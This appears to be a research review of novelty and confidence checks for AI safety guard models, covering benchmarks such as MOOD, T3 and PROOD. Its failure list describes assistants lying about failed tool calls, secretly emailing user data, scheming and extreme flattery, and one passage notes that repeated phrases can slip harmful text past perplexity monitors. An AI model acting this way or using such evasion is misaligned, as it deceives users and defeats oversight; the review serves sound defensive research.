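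Hubs also appear in language models. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) compared the hidden states of 50,000 text fragments at a time in five models. Distances varied more than in the Gaussian example, but some fragments were still among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others, often despite having no similarity in meaning.

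This matters most if the operator estimates the judge's accuracy from the closest examples, as VEGA does for molecules. A few hubs could determine the estimate for many unrelated inputs, while many carefully labelled examples would never be used. Reducing the number of dimensions may not help, because hubs depend on the data's intrinsic dimension. Nielsen and colleagues recommend methods designed to reduce hubs, such as local scaling, which adjusts each distance for how far the two points usually are from their own neighbours.

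### Changes of subject and changes of style

A text can be unfamiliar because of what it is about or because of how someone wrote it. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) makes a related distinction between semantic shift, which affects the features that determine the label, and background shift, which affects other features. For a safety judge, a new type of harm would be a semantic shift, and a new language or a role-play format would be a background shift. Whether a shift is semantic or background depends on the task. Moving from film reviews to restaurant reviews is a background shift for a model that only decides whether a review is positive.

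The researchers compared a classifier's confidence with perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

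Perplexity detected 11 of 12 background shifts better than low confidence did, but low confidence was better for both semantic shifts. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the new texts in five of the tests.

| Familiar texts | New texts | Shift | Perplexity | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs from other sources (RTE) | Background | 0.946 | 0.787 |
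| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four encyclopedia categories | The other ten categories | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Similar pairs with a phrase repeated five times | Background | 0.196 | 0.516 |

Detecting a change of style doesn't show whether a classifier will be less accurate. The classifier trained on film reviews was right on 93.8% of film reviews and 94.4% of the business reviews, so a perplexity check would have rejected many good verdicts. A check would have been useful on the RTE sentence pairs, where the classifier's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%.

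The repeated phrase, "and true is true", made the new texts easier to predict, so perplexity ranked them as more familiar than the originals. Someone trying to get a harmful text past a perplexity check could use repetition in the same way.

Embedding distances can also detect changes of subject. Podolskiy and colleagues tested this on the 150 kinds of request by measuring each request's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest of the 150 centres. This detected unsupported requests with an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for low confidence. With thresholds set to catch 95% of unsupported requests, the distance check wrongly rejected 6.8% of supported ones and the confidence check 11.6%. Euclidean distance did much worse than Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis check struggled with unsupported requests that were closely related to supported ones. For example, it accepted requests to read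 a friend's text message because the assistant could send text messages.

The 150 categories probably helped because the model had to distinguish many subjects. A judge with only two labels needs to distinguish subjects less, which fits the single line that Feng and colleagues found.

More recent work suggests that perplexity and distance detect different things in conversations too. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity worked well when unusual wording ran through a whole response, as in extreme flattery, but poorly when only a few tokens were unusual, as in an error message from a failed software call, because averaging over the whole response hid them. Adding Mahalanobis distance to a guard model helped most with conversations whose hidden states lay far from the boundary between safe and unsafe. Whether such additions help enough to justify the extra false alarms is a separate question.

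Harmful texts don't have to be unfamiliar in either way. *TAD-Bench* (2025) found that spam formed compact clusters in embeddings, but hate speech and offensive language were scattered among ordinary texts. A hateful post that looks like the harmless posts around it will get a low novelty score, even if the judge's verdict on it is wrong. The problem is worst when a harmful text differs from a harmless one by a single word.

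### Off-topic questions in a retrieval system

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested these ideas on chatbots that look up documents before answering. Its check assesses whether the documents can support an answer, while a separate policy filter determines whether the answer is allowed. The two results can differ because a question about hiding drug use could closely match a collection on substance use and still break the rules.

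The researchers represented each text with 768 numbers and used principal component analysis to find the main directions along which the documents vary. They then kept either the directions with the most variance or those that best separated on-topic from off-topic example questions. In one method, the program gives a new question the majority label of the example questions within a fixed radius. If there are none, it labels the question off topic.

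In a test on COVID-19 vaccines, the ball method was right on 98.5% of questions, using an average of 13 directions. Mahalanobis distance on all 768 numbers was right on 99.0%. But the test was easy because the off-topic questions came from other subject areas.

A harder test used 201 messages that users of the message board 4chan sent in an attack on a real vaccine chatbot. Accuracy ranged from 35% to 77%, depending on the method. Even the higher scores may not reflect much skill, because three methods scored exactly 76.6%. They would all get that score by rejecting every message if 76.6% of the messages were off topic. Consistent with this, the researchers report that most messages fell outside the area their distance-based methods had learned.

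Another experiment used 150 rephrased vaccine questions and 150 off-topic messages from 4chan. It compared GPT-4o as a detector with a Gaussian mixture trained on real vaccine questions and off-topic questions written by GPT-4o.

| Result | Gaussian mixture | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic messages caught, of 150 | 48 | 89 |
| Vaccine questions wrongly rejected, of 150 | 16 | 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 61% | 72% |
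| Time per question | 26 millionths of a second, after embedding | 3.2 seconds |

The mixture missed two-thirds of the off-topic messages, although Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call the accuracy comparable. The artificial questions in its training data were apparently a poor substitute for what hostile users write. An operator who tests a novelty check only on invented attacks could overestimate it in the same way.

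The mixture tended to catch the messages that got less relevant answers. People rated the relevance of the chatbot's answers from 1 to 5. Answers to off-topic messages averaged 4.04 when the mixture caught the message and 4.54 when it missed it. Answers to vaccine questions averaged 4.75 when the mixture accepted the question and 4.34 when it wrongly rejected it.

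## Do these checks help when added to guard models?

A novelty check can catch harmful conversations that a guard model misses, but it can also raise false alarms on harmless conversations that look unusual. Feng and colleagues measured both effects in May 2026 with the MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark.

### Seven failures kept out of training

To test guards on failures that were new to them, Feng and colleagues trained their own on data that left out seven kinds:

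- **Jailbreaks:** the user hides a harmful request in a cipher, in irrelevant text or in a fictional setting.
- **Function-call deception, missing tools:** a playlist program returns an error, for example, and the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready.
- **Function-call deception, hidden calls:** the user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant also emails the user's data to someone without mentioning it.
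- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes a program with a security hole.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning reveals a hidden plan to harm the user.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant showers the user with praise, even for skipping a safety check.
- **Controlling:** the assistant gives subtly bad advice that leaves the user easier to exploit.

To confirm that these failures were new, the researchers gave a language model a description of each one and had it look for matches. It found matches in at least 92.8% of the conversations in each test set and in at most 7.8% of the guard's training conversations. Most of the training matches the researchers examined were the language model's mistakes.

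Each guard gives a conversation a score for how likely it is to be unsafe. The researchers added a novelty score to it:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_novelty(x)

The weight λ is needed partly because the scores have different scales, with Mahalanobis distances typically between 50 and 100 and guard scores much smaller. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't reduce the share of familiar harmful conversations caught. They set it without using any of the seven new failures, as an operator who can't foresee new failures would have to.

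They then set the threshold so that each system flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations. The table shows the percentage of harmful conversations flagged by a guard built on Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google.

| Harmful conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
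| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

The published averages include the familiar kinds of harm. On the seven new kinds of failure alone, the guard caught 31.3%, and adding both novelty scores raised that to 39.2%. Jailbreaks account for more than two-fifths of the improvement. The checks barely helped with function-call deception and insecure code, where the guard was weakest.

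An ensemble of five guards averaged 37.1%, slightly worse than a single guard. Feng and colleagues took the highest of the five scores, hoping that the guards would disagree about unfamiliar conversations, but the guards' scores were highly correlated.

Mahalanobis distance raised the average by 6.0 percentage points when computed from the guard's hidden state at the last token, but by only 0.5 points when computed from the hidden states averaged over all tokens. The last token may work better because the guard learned to base its verdict on it.

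Feng and colleagues also compared adding novelty checks to a guard with using a larger guard. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard with both checks averaged 36.7%, slightly more than the 32-billion-parameter version without them (36.0%). But the smallest Gemma guard with both checks averaged 34.8%, less than the largest Gemma guard without them (40.4%).

Training on examples of other failures helped more than either check. When the researchers trained the Gemma 2 9B guard on six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh, it caught 82% of scheming, 41% of hidden calls and 31% of missing-tool deception, but only 2% of insecure code. The average over the seven was 52%. Some of the failures resemble each other, especially the two kinds of function-call deception, so this isn't a pure test of unfamiliar harm.

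### Perplexity as a measure of density

Perplexity is for text roughly what kernel density is for points. It depends on p(x), the probability that a language model gives the whole text, and adjusts for the number of tokens, T:

perplexity = p(x)^(−1/T)

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the safe training conversations only, so a high perplexity meant that a conversation was unlike those.

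Averaging over tokens can hide a short anomaly. Suppose the model gives each of a response's 200 tokens a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. If ten of them instead have a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity rises only to 5.3. A response in which every token has a probability of 1/8 has a higher perplexity, 8, although none of its tokens is very surprising.

In one of MOOD's function-call conversations, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator, but only a few tokens have high perplexity, and the rest of the conversation dilutes them. Scoring short passages separately would reduce the dilution, but longer conversations would then have more chances to raise a false alarm. Scoring them separately might still miss the playlist lie, since "your playlist is ready" is an ordinary sentence that is wrong only because of the error before it.

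*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares the probabilities a model gives a text before and after fine-tuning on familiar data. Both versions easily predict a repeated phrase, so the comparison should be harder to fool with repetition than perplexity alone, but it requires running two models.

### The cost in false alarms

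The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to familiar conversations. The false-alarm rates were very different on the harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The table also includes a check in which Feng and colleagues prompted a general-purpose model to rate how certain it was about the conversation.

| System | Average harmful caught (%) | Harmless Swahili flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8 | 0.0 |
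| With prompted uncertainty | 41.2 | 1.1 |
| With perplexity | 43.1 | 10.9 |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8 | 98.4 |
| With both perplexity and Mahalanobis | 45.7 | 97.8 |
| With Mahalanobis and 20 Swahili examples | 44.8 | 7.6 |

Even a small amount of unfamiliar traffic can cause most of the false alarms. If 2% of harmless conversations were in Swahili and the rest were familiar, the Mahalanobis system would flag about 3% of all harmless conversations, and two-thirds of those would be in Swahili. Adding the 20 examples would reduce the flagged share to about 1.1% without reducing the share of harmful conversations caught. But the operator has to discover each kind of harmless, unfamiliar input before adding examples of it.

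Perplexity may be the better choice for an operator who expects many such inputs. Its average was 1.7 points lower than that of Mahalanobis distance, but it raised about a ninth as many false alarms in Swahili.

### Modelling what is acceptable

In MOOD, the novelty score supplements a guard that has learned from harmful examples. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, go further and do without the guard. Their method, T3, learns only from acceptable prompts and treats departures from them as potential threats:

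1. Three embedding models each convert the text into a list of numbers.
2. For each embedding, the program draws a ball around every reference prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It records whether the new text falls inside any of these balls, and how many.
3. The program draws a similar ball around the new text, reaching its k-th nearest neighbour among the other texts being tested. It records whether the ball contains any reference prompts, and how many.
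4. A Gaussian mixture or one-class support vector machine, fitted to these 12 numbers for safe prompts, scores how unusual the new text's numbers are.

Step 3 makes a prompt's score depend on the other prompts in the test. If a program scores thousands of hateful posts together, each post's nearest neighbours are other hateful posts, so its ball is small and probably contains no reference prompts. A single hateful post among ordinary requests would have a larger ball, which could reach some reference prompts and make the post look more typical. Removing the two numbers from step 3 raised the main error rate from under 2% to between 21% and 35% on four test sets.

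Ganguly and colleagues define that rate as the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. But the published figures don't fit this definition. In one test, the reported rate of 4.35% matches 2 of the 46 jailbreaks but no whole number of the 250 safe prompts. In another, the reported 22.17% matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. So the rates appear to be the share of harmful prompts missed when the threshold accepts 95% of safe ones. On live traffic, that threshold would flag about 500 of every 10,000 harmless prompts resembling the reference set.

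The table gives results for the support vector version, with about 40,000 reference prompts from collections of everyday instructions. DuoGuard is a small guard model that Ganguly and colleagues used for comparison.

| Source of harmful texts | T3 AUROC | DuoGuard AUROC | T3 reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.994 | 0.827 | 2.0% |
| Davidson | 0.991 | 0.895 | 3.5% |
| Civil Comments | 0.968 | 0.879 | 17.2% |
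| AdvBench | 0.958 | 0.824 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 0.682 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 0.801 | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails | 0.608 | 0.853 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 0.842 | 87.6% |

T3 did best on the first three sets, which contain social-media posts and online comments. The safe half of each test came from the same instruction collections as the reference set. A method could therefore score well just by distinguishing posts from instructions, even if it would also flag harmless posts. The multilingual tests have a similar weakness. T3's AUROC was about 0.98 on toxic texts in each of 14 languages, but Ganguly and colleagues did not report how many harmless texts it flagged in each language. The Swahili result in MOOD shows that the rate of false flags in a single language can matter a lot.

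The researchers counted every adversarial prompt in WildGuardMix as harmful, even when its request was labelled harmless. T3 therefore got credit for flagging a strange but harmless role-play.

OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and safe prompts that sound dangerous, provided a better test because both kinds came from the same benchmark. With 3,500 of the safe prompts as its reference set, T3 reached an AUROC of 0.934. This suggests that novelty can separate harmful from harmless requests when the reference set contains the right kind of harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 had a lower AUROC (0.891) but a lower reported error rate (14.8%, compared with 25.2% for T3).

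T3 failed when acceptable and harmful texts were too similar. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where people had chosen the better of two responses, its AUROC was about 0.5. The chosen responses contained a lot of toxic content, and pairs often differed by only a few words. Simpler novelty checks could rank inputs the wrong way round. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.272 on AdvBench, meaning it usually rated harmful requests as more typical than safe ones.

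T3's error rate also depended on the embedding model. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter embedding model, its error rate on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to 41.1%. An operator who changes the embedding model would need to test the whole system again.

### Examining the prompt and response together

T3's main tests score prompts, but a prompt like "How can I kill a child?" could be a threat or a question about stopping a "child process" on a computer. The response often shows which it is, so *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) combines the embeddings of the prompt and the response.

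For a category such as "harmful or illegal", Llama 3 writes 200 prompts that belong to it and 200 that don't, and then answers them. The program joins each prompt's embedding to its response's embedding and fits one Gaussian distribution to each group. It classifies a new pair using the log-likelihood ratio:

Λ(x) = log p_in(x) − log p_out(x)

p_in is the density for examples in the category, and p_out is the density for the others. A positive value is evidence that an example belongs to the category. There are too few examples to estimate a full covariance matrix, so the program keeps only each coordinate's variance and the covariance between matching coordinates of the prompt and response. A version with the full matrix had an F1 score of zero on all three test sets.

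On AdvBench, PROOD's F1 was 0.934, compared with 0.871 for COOD, which uses only prompts. Most of the improvement probably came from adding the response, because F1 was still 0.922 when Tint applied a scoring function like COOD's to the joint embeddings. The rest could come from differences in how the methods calculate their scores. The paper's other figures for COOD warrant caution because they are inconsistent. It reports a false-alarm rate of 7.8% when COOD catches 95% of harmful prompts, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.876, but it gives the AUROC as 0.821.

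PROOD is closer to a small safety judge trained on artificial examples. It doesn't measure how unfamiliar an input is, although Tint calls it out-of-distribution detection. An ordinary threat would score high, while a harmless conversation in an unfamiliar language might not. The difference is clear in PROOD's test on the TrustLLM benchmark, where the category was "impossible to answer" and the prompts asked for things like the current weather.

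### Flagging an input or withholding a verdict

When an input has a high novelty score, an operator can either flag it as harmful or withhold the judge's verdict and send the input for review. Flagging makes sense if unfamiliar inputs are usually harmful, and withholding the verdict does if the judge is often wrong about them, whether or not they are harmful.

Suppose a judge labels 100 unfamiliar inputs harmless, but 20 are harmful. Accepting the verdicts misses those 20. Flagging all 100 inputs catches them but creates 80 false alarms. Withholding the verdicts and sending every input to reviewers avoids all errors if the reviewers are always right, but requires 100 reviews. If we treat each error as equivalent to ten reviews, accepting the verdicts is equivalent to 200 reviews, flagging everything to 800, and withholding to 100. If 95 of the inputs were harmful, flagging everything would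 be the best option, because its 5 false alarms would be equivalent to only 50 reviews.

MOOD, T3 and PROOD all measured flagging, so their scores rise when harmful inputs are flagged and fall when harmless ones are. In the Swahili test, the guard judged every harmless conversation correctly, but flagging turned 98.4% of those verdicts into false alarms. Withholding the verdicts would have sent the same conversations for review, which is expensive but doesn't label harmless conversations as harmful.

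The MOOD results can't show whether withholding verdicts would work, because each new failure appears only in harmful conversations and Swahili appears only in harmless ones. MOOD's combined score is also better suited to flagging conversations than to withholding verdicts. A conversation that the guard correctly and confidently calls harmful gets a high score, even though there is no reason to withhold that verdict. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a rule for withholding that also adds two terms, but its first term is the verdict's expected error instead of the probability of harm. The second is how much more likely the input is to come from the new source than from the familiar one.

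Better novelty detection doesn't guarantee better decisions about which verdicts to accept. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) found that improving novelty detection in image classifiers often made these decisions worse. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) explains that the usual measures of novelty detection leave out accuracy on the accepted inputs. Researchers still rarely evaluate novelty detection and acceptance decisions together, according to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026).

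To test withholding verdicts on MOOD, researchers would need both harmful and harmless examples of each unfamiliar kind of conversation, such as insecure and secure code. They would record whether the guard judged each conversation correctly, then withhold verdicts on the most novel conversations first and calculate the error rate among the remaining verdicts as they withheld more. The novelty check would be useful if that error rate fell faster than when verdicts were withheld at random. Researchers would also need to choose the novelty threshold without using the kinds of conversation in the test.

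Some studies already use parts of this design. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) removed the inputs with the least favourable scores and measured a classifier's performance on the rest, including on toxicity data from a new source. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested withholding verdicts across three guard models and 13 datasets, using models that directly predict whether a verdict is correct.

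T3 needs a different additional test because its existing results don't show how well it flags harm within a single kind of text. Researchers could keep the original reference set and compare how often T3 flags hateful and harmless posts from the same website, or harmful and harmless prompts in Hindi. If T3 flagged both groups equally often, it would be detecting the source or language instead of the harm.

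## Is unfamiliarity or low confidence the better sign of a wrong verdict?

An operator who plans to withhold some verdicts must decide which to doubt first. A novelty score ranks the least familiar inputs first, while a confidence score ranks the judge's least certain verdicts first. These rankings can be very different. For example, a judge may be 99% confident about a role-play unlike anything in the reference set, but only 55% confident about an ordinary question that is borderline under the policy.

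A novelty score uses neither the labels nor the judge's verdict. A confidence score usually reflects how far the input is from the decision boundary, where the verdict changes from harmless to harmful.

### Ranking predictions in ten chemical datasets

*Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models* (Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues, 2017) compared both kinds of score on ten datasets of 186 to more than 7,000 compounds. Each dataset divides compounds into two classes, such as those that cause mutations in bacteria and those that don't.

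The researchers used six types of classifier: random forests, neural networks, support vector machines, nearest-neighbour voting, linear discriminant analysis (which draws a straight boundary between the classes) and boosted stumps (a weighted vote of one-question decision trees). They split each dataset into five parts and made predictions for each part using classifiers trained on the other four.

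All seven novelty scores compared a compound with its five nearest training compounds. One was the average cosine similarity to them. The other six were Euclidean and Tanimoto versions of three measures: the distance to the fifth neighbour, the average distance to all five, and the length of the average vector from the compound to its neighbours. That vector is long when the neighbours all lie in the same direction, as they do for a compound at the edge of the data. Most of the confidence scores were estimated class probabilities, and others measured how much the members of an ensemble disagreed.

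To compare the scores, the researchers used a variant of AUROC. They ranked compounds from the most reliable prediction of one class, through the doubtful cases, to the most reliable prediction of the other. AUROC is then the probability that a random member of the first class ranks above a random member of the second. Even a random order within each predicted class does well if the classifier is accurate:

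AUROC of a random order = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

AUROC of a perfect order = 1 − (1 − sensitivity)(1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of the first class that the classifier gets right, and specificity is the same share for the second class. The random forest had a sensitivity of 0.823 and a specificity of 0.770 on the mutation data, so a score could range from about 0.797 for a random order to 0.959 for a perfect one. The table shows the random forest's results on five of the datasets.

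| Property predicted | Class probability | Cosine similarity | Average Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations in bacteria | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Blocking a liver enzyme (CYP1A2) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Blocking a heart channel (hERG) | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Blocking a clotting enzyme (FXa) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Liver toxicity | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

On the mutation data, ranking predictions by class probability achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over a random order, and ranking them by cosine similarity achieved about a tenth. No novelty score beat any of the same classifier's confidence scores on any of the ten datasets, with any of the six classifiers, although a few tied. Depending on the classifier, class probability ranked predictions significantly better than chance on nine or ten of the datasets, while cosine similarity, usually the best novelty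 score, did so on four to seven.

Confidence was most useful for spotting wrong predictions on problems of medium difficulty. On the clotting enzyme, the random forest made so few errors that even a random order scored 0.954. On liver toxicity, the classifier was so poor that its probabilities were unreliable too. On the mutation data, the error rate was below 10% among the most confident 30% of predictions and rose sharply among the least confident 10% to 20%, but it rose little or not at all with novelty.

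Klingspohn and colleagues explain that an isolated compound may lie in a sparse region where the classifier has put the boundary in the wrong place, or far from the boundary on the correct side, where the prediction is easy. A novelty score flags both. The same can happen with a safety judge, since an unusually graphic threat may be unlike every reference example and still be easy to recognise as harmful.

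They conclude that anyone who wants to reduce errors must use confidence. The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because they split nine of the ten datasets at random, so most test compounds probably had close relatives in the training set. The results are strong evidence about errors on fairly familiar inputs, but they don't show which score works better on a new family of compounds.

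### Adding distance to confidence

If the two scores contain different information, combining them might work better than using either alone. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested this on an image classifier that misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. The distance score measured how far an image's internal features were from the average for correctly classified images of the predicted class. Unlike a pure novelty score, it therefore depended on the classifier's verdict.

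Gogulapati combined three signals using logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. The signals were the highest class probability, the distance, and entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. The table shows how well each score ranked errors, and how many errors were among the 5,000 or 9,000 most trusted predictions.

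| Score | AUROC for errors | Errors in 5,000 | Errors in 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.923 | 8 | 283 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 461 |
| All three signals | 0.881 | 34 | 286 |

Adding distance made the ranking worse, mostly among the predictions the classifier was most confident about. Gogulapati suggests this may be because most correct predictions have almost the same very high confidence, so even a little noise from the distance score can reorder them and move errors towards the top. The logistic regression also learned from only 76 errors, and it was trained to give accurate probabilities rather than a good ranking.

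The result comes from one training run and a simple distance measure. ShiftGuard used only familiar images, so, like the chemical study, it can't show whether distance would help when the source of the inputs changes.

### Similarity limits and neighbours' labels

Wilm, Stork and colleagues (2019), in *Skin Doctor*, compared limits on similarity and confidence for models that predict whether a compound can cause skin allergies. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance:

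MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The table gives results for a random forest on 284 test compounds. TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative predictions, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of misses. Similarity is the average Tanimoto similarity to the five nearest training compounds, and confidence is the distance between the predicted probability and the threshold for calling a compound an allergen.

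| Predictions accepted | Compounds kept | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 284 (100%) | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Similarity at least 0.50 | 273 (96%) | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Similarity at least 0.75 | 79 (28%) | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Confidence at least 0.15 | 175 (62%) | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Confidence at least 0.35 | 66 (23%) | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbour has the predicted label | 197 (69%) | 0.89 | 0.77 |
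| Three nearest neighbours have the predicted label | 113 (40%) | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The strict similarity limit raised MCC from 0.41 to 0.59 but rejected almost three-quarters of the compounds. The looser confidence limit kept more than twice as many compounds as the similarity limit and still gave a higher MCC.

The loose similarity limit rejected only 11 compounds, so it shows little benefit in the table. But the model was right on just five of those 11 and missed all five allergens among them. A novelty check may therefore catch the few inputs on which a model is worthless, even if it does little for overall accuracy, although 11 compounds are too few to be sure.

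The best results came from checking whether the nearest training compounds had the same label as the prediction. This check uses distance only to find the neighbours, then uses their labels, which a novelty score ignores. The random forest reached 0.98 with this check, but the other four models reached only 0.79 to 0.81. The check also fails at activity cliffs, where very similar compounds have opposite labels.

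Wilm and colleagues recommend relying on a prediction only if it passes a loose similarity limit, a confidence limit and a check against the nearest neighbour's label. An operator with human-labelled conversations could apply the neighbour check to a safety judge by finding the conversations closest to the new one and checking whether their labels match the judge's verdict.

### Do both scores answer the wrong question?

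Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither distance nor confidence can reliably show whether an input comes from a new source. Distance shows whether the model's internal features for the input are unusual, while low confidence shows that none of the model's existing labels is clearly the most likely. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a dog, because it learned only the features that separate cats from dogs.

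One of their arguments against distance is that training can erase the differences that matter, as it can in a judge's hidden states. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the network had never needed to tell cats from dogs.

Even when the features contain the difference, irrelevant features may obscure it in a distance calculation. On larger networks, using only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required the new images, and directions that worked for one new source often made detection worse for another.

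Density has a related weakness. By Bayes' rule, the relative chance that an input x is new depends on two densities:

p(x | new) / p(x | familiar)

A density check estimates only the denominator, the density of familiar values. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values gives −2 and 2 the same novelty score, although 2 is far more likely to be new. Its AUROC is 0.86, while treating higher values as more novel gives 0.92. Choosing that rule requires some idea of what the new values look like.

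The researchers argue against relying on confidence because familiar inputs can be ambiguous and new ones can be unambiguous. Networks had low confidence on photographs showing several objects, even though these came from the familiar collection. Across 14 networks and several confidence scores, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of more than 60% of new ones.

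All of this concerns finding inputs from a new source, while the user of a safety judge wants to find wrong verdicts. In the image experiments the two goals coincide, because a new object belongs to none of the classes, so any label it gets is wrong. A safety judge has only two labels, and under a clear policy one of them is right for every input, so its verdict can be right even when the type of harm is new to it.

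If the goal is to catch errors, ambiguous photographs are a reason to prefer low confidence over unfamiliarity as the warning sign. A network that gives two labels similar probabilities is more likely to pick the wrong one, so a user would want that prediction reviewed wherever the photograph came from.

The goal also matters in the researchers' language test. They used a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted more than 95% of pairs from another collection, SNLI. The threshold clearly failed to detect the different source, but many of the accepted answers could be correct because SNLI uses the same three labels. The threshold also accepted more than 92% of examples from QNLI, which is more worrying because QNLI involves a different task,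 deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

Safety judges can make confident errors on new inputs, and low confidence won't flag those. A judge's hidden states can also lack features needed to detect a likely error, which makes both confidence and distance from familiar inputs less reliable when they are computed from those states. A separate embedding model might help with the missing features, since its own features don't depend on what the judge learned.

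Li and colleagues also tried adding the two scores together, which helped some networks on one set of new images but had no clear advantage on two others. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when that class's training examples resembled the new inputs. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples, could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

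### Why confidence can fail on unfamiliar inputs

A simple model of a judge's last step shows how it can be confident where it has no evidence:

z = w·h + b

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. If an input is unusual in a direction at right angles to w, z doesn't change, so confidence stays the same however strange the input is. If it is unusual along w, confidence rises. Moving from z = 2 to z = 6 raises the probability from 88% to 99.8%, even if the judge saw no training examples that far out.

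Liu and colleagues found signs of both problems in guard models. When they replaced the user's message with the single word "unsafe", which isn't a harmful request, Llama Guard's probability that the message was safe was 18%, compared with 76% for a blank space. They also gave Llama Guard 3 a blank response, which can't be harmful. Its average probability that the response was safe was 63% after harmless prompts but only 16% after harmful ones. The prompt strongly affected the model's confidence in a verdict that was supposed to be about the response.

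Calibration also changed with the model that wrote the responses. On answers to jailbreak attempts, Llama Guard's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.5 percentage points for responses from Llama 2 and 49.4 for those from Solar, another open model. WildGuard's gap ranged from 9.2 to 37.3 points. A stated confidence of 90% can therefore correspond to a different accuracy when the guard checks a different chatbot.

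A large gap between confidence and accuracy can also come from underconfidence. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 and a gap of 34.9 points. With an F1 that high, at most about 13% of verdicts can be wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most about 13 points of the gap. If both figures are right, the rest must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence.

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to correct the probabilities without retraining the guards, and none worked in every case. One of them, contextual calibration, measures a guard's bias on a blank input and adjusts its other outputs to compensate. When the guards classified responses, this reduced the average gap for the original Llama Guard from 22.7 to 19.1 points but raised it for another guard, MD-Judge, from 11.4 to 33.3.

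The order of the confidence scores can be poor too. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a model's ranking with a perfect one, which accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If overall accuracy is a and the answer rate is c, accuracy under perfect ranking is:

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

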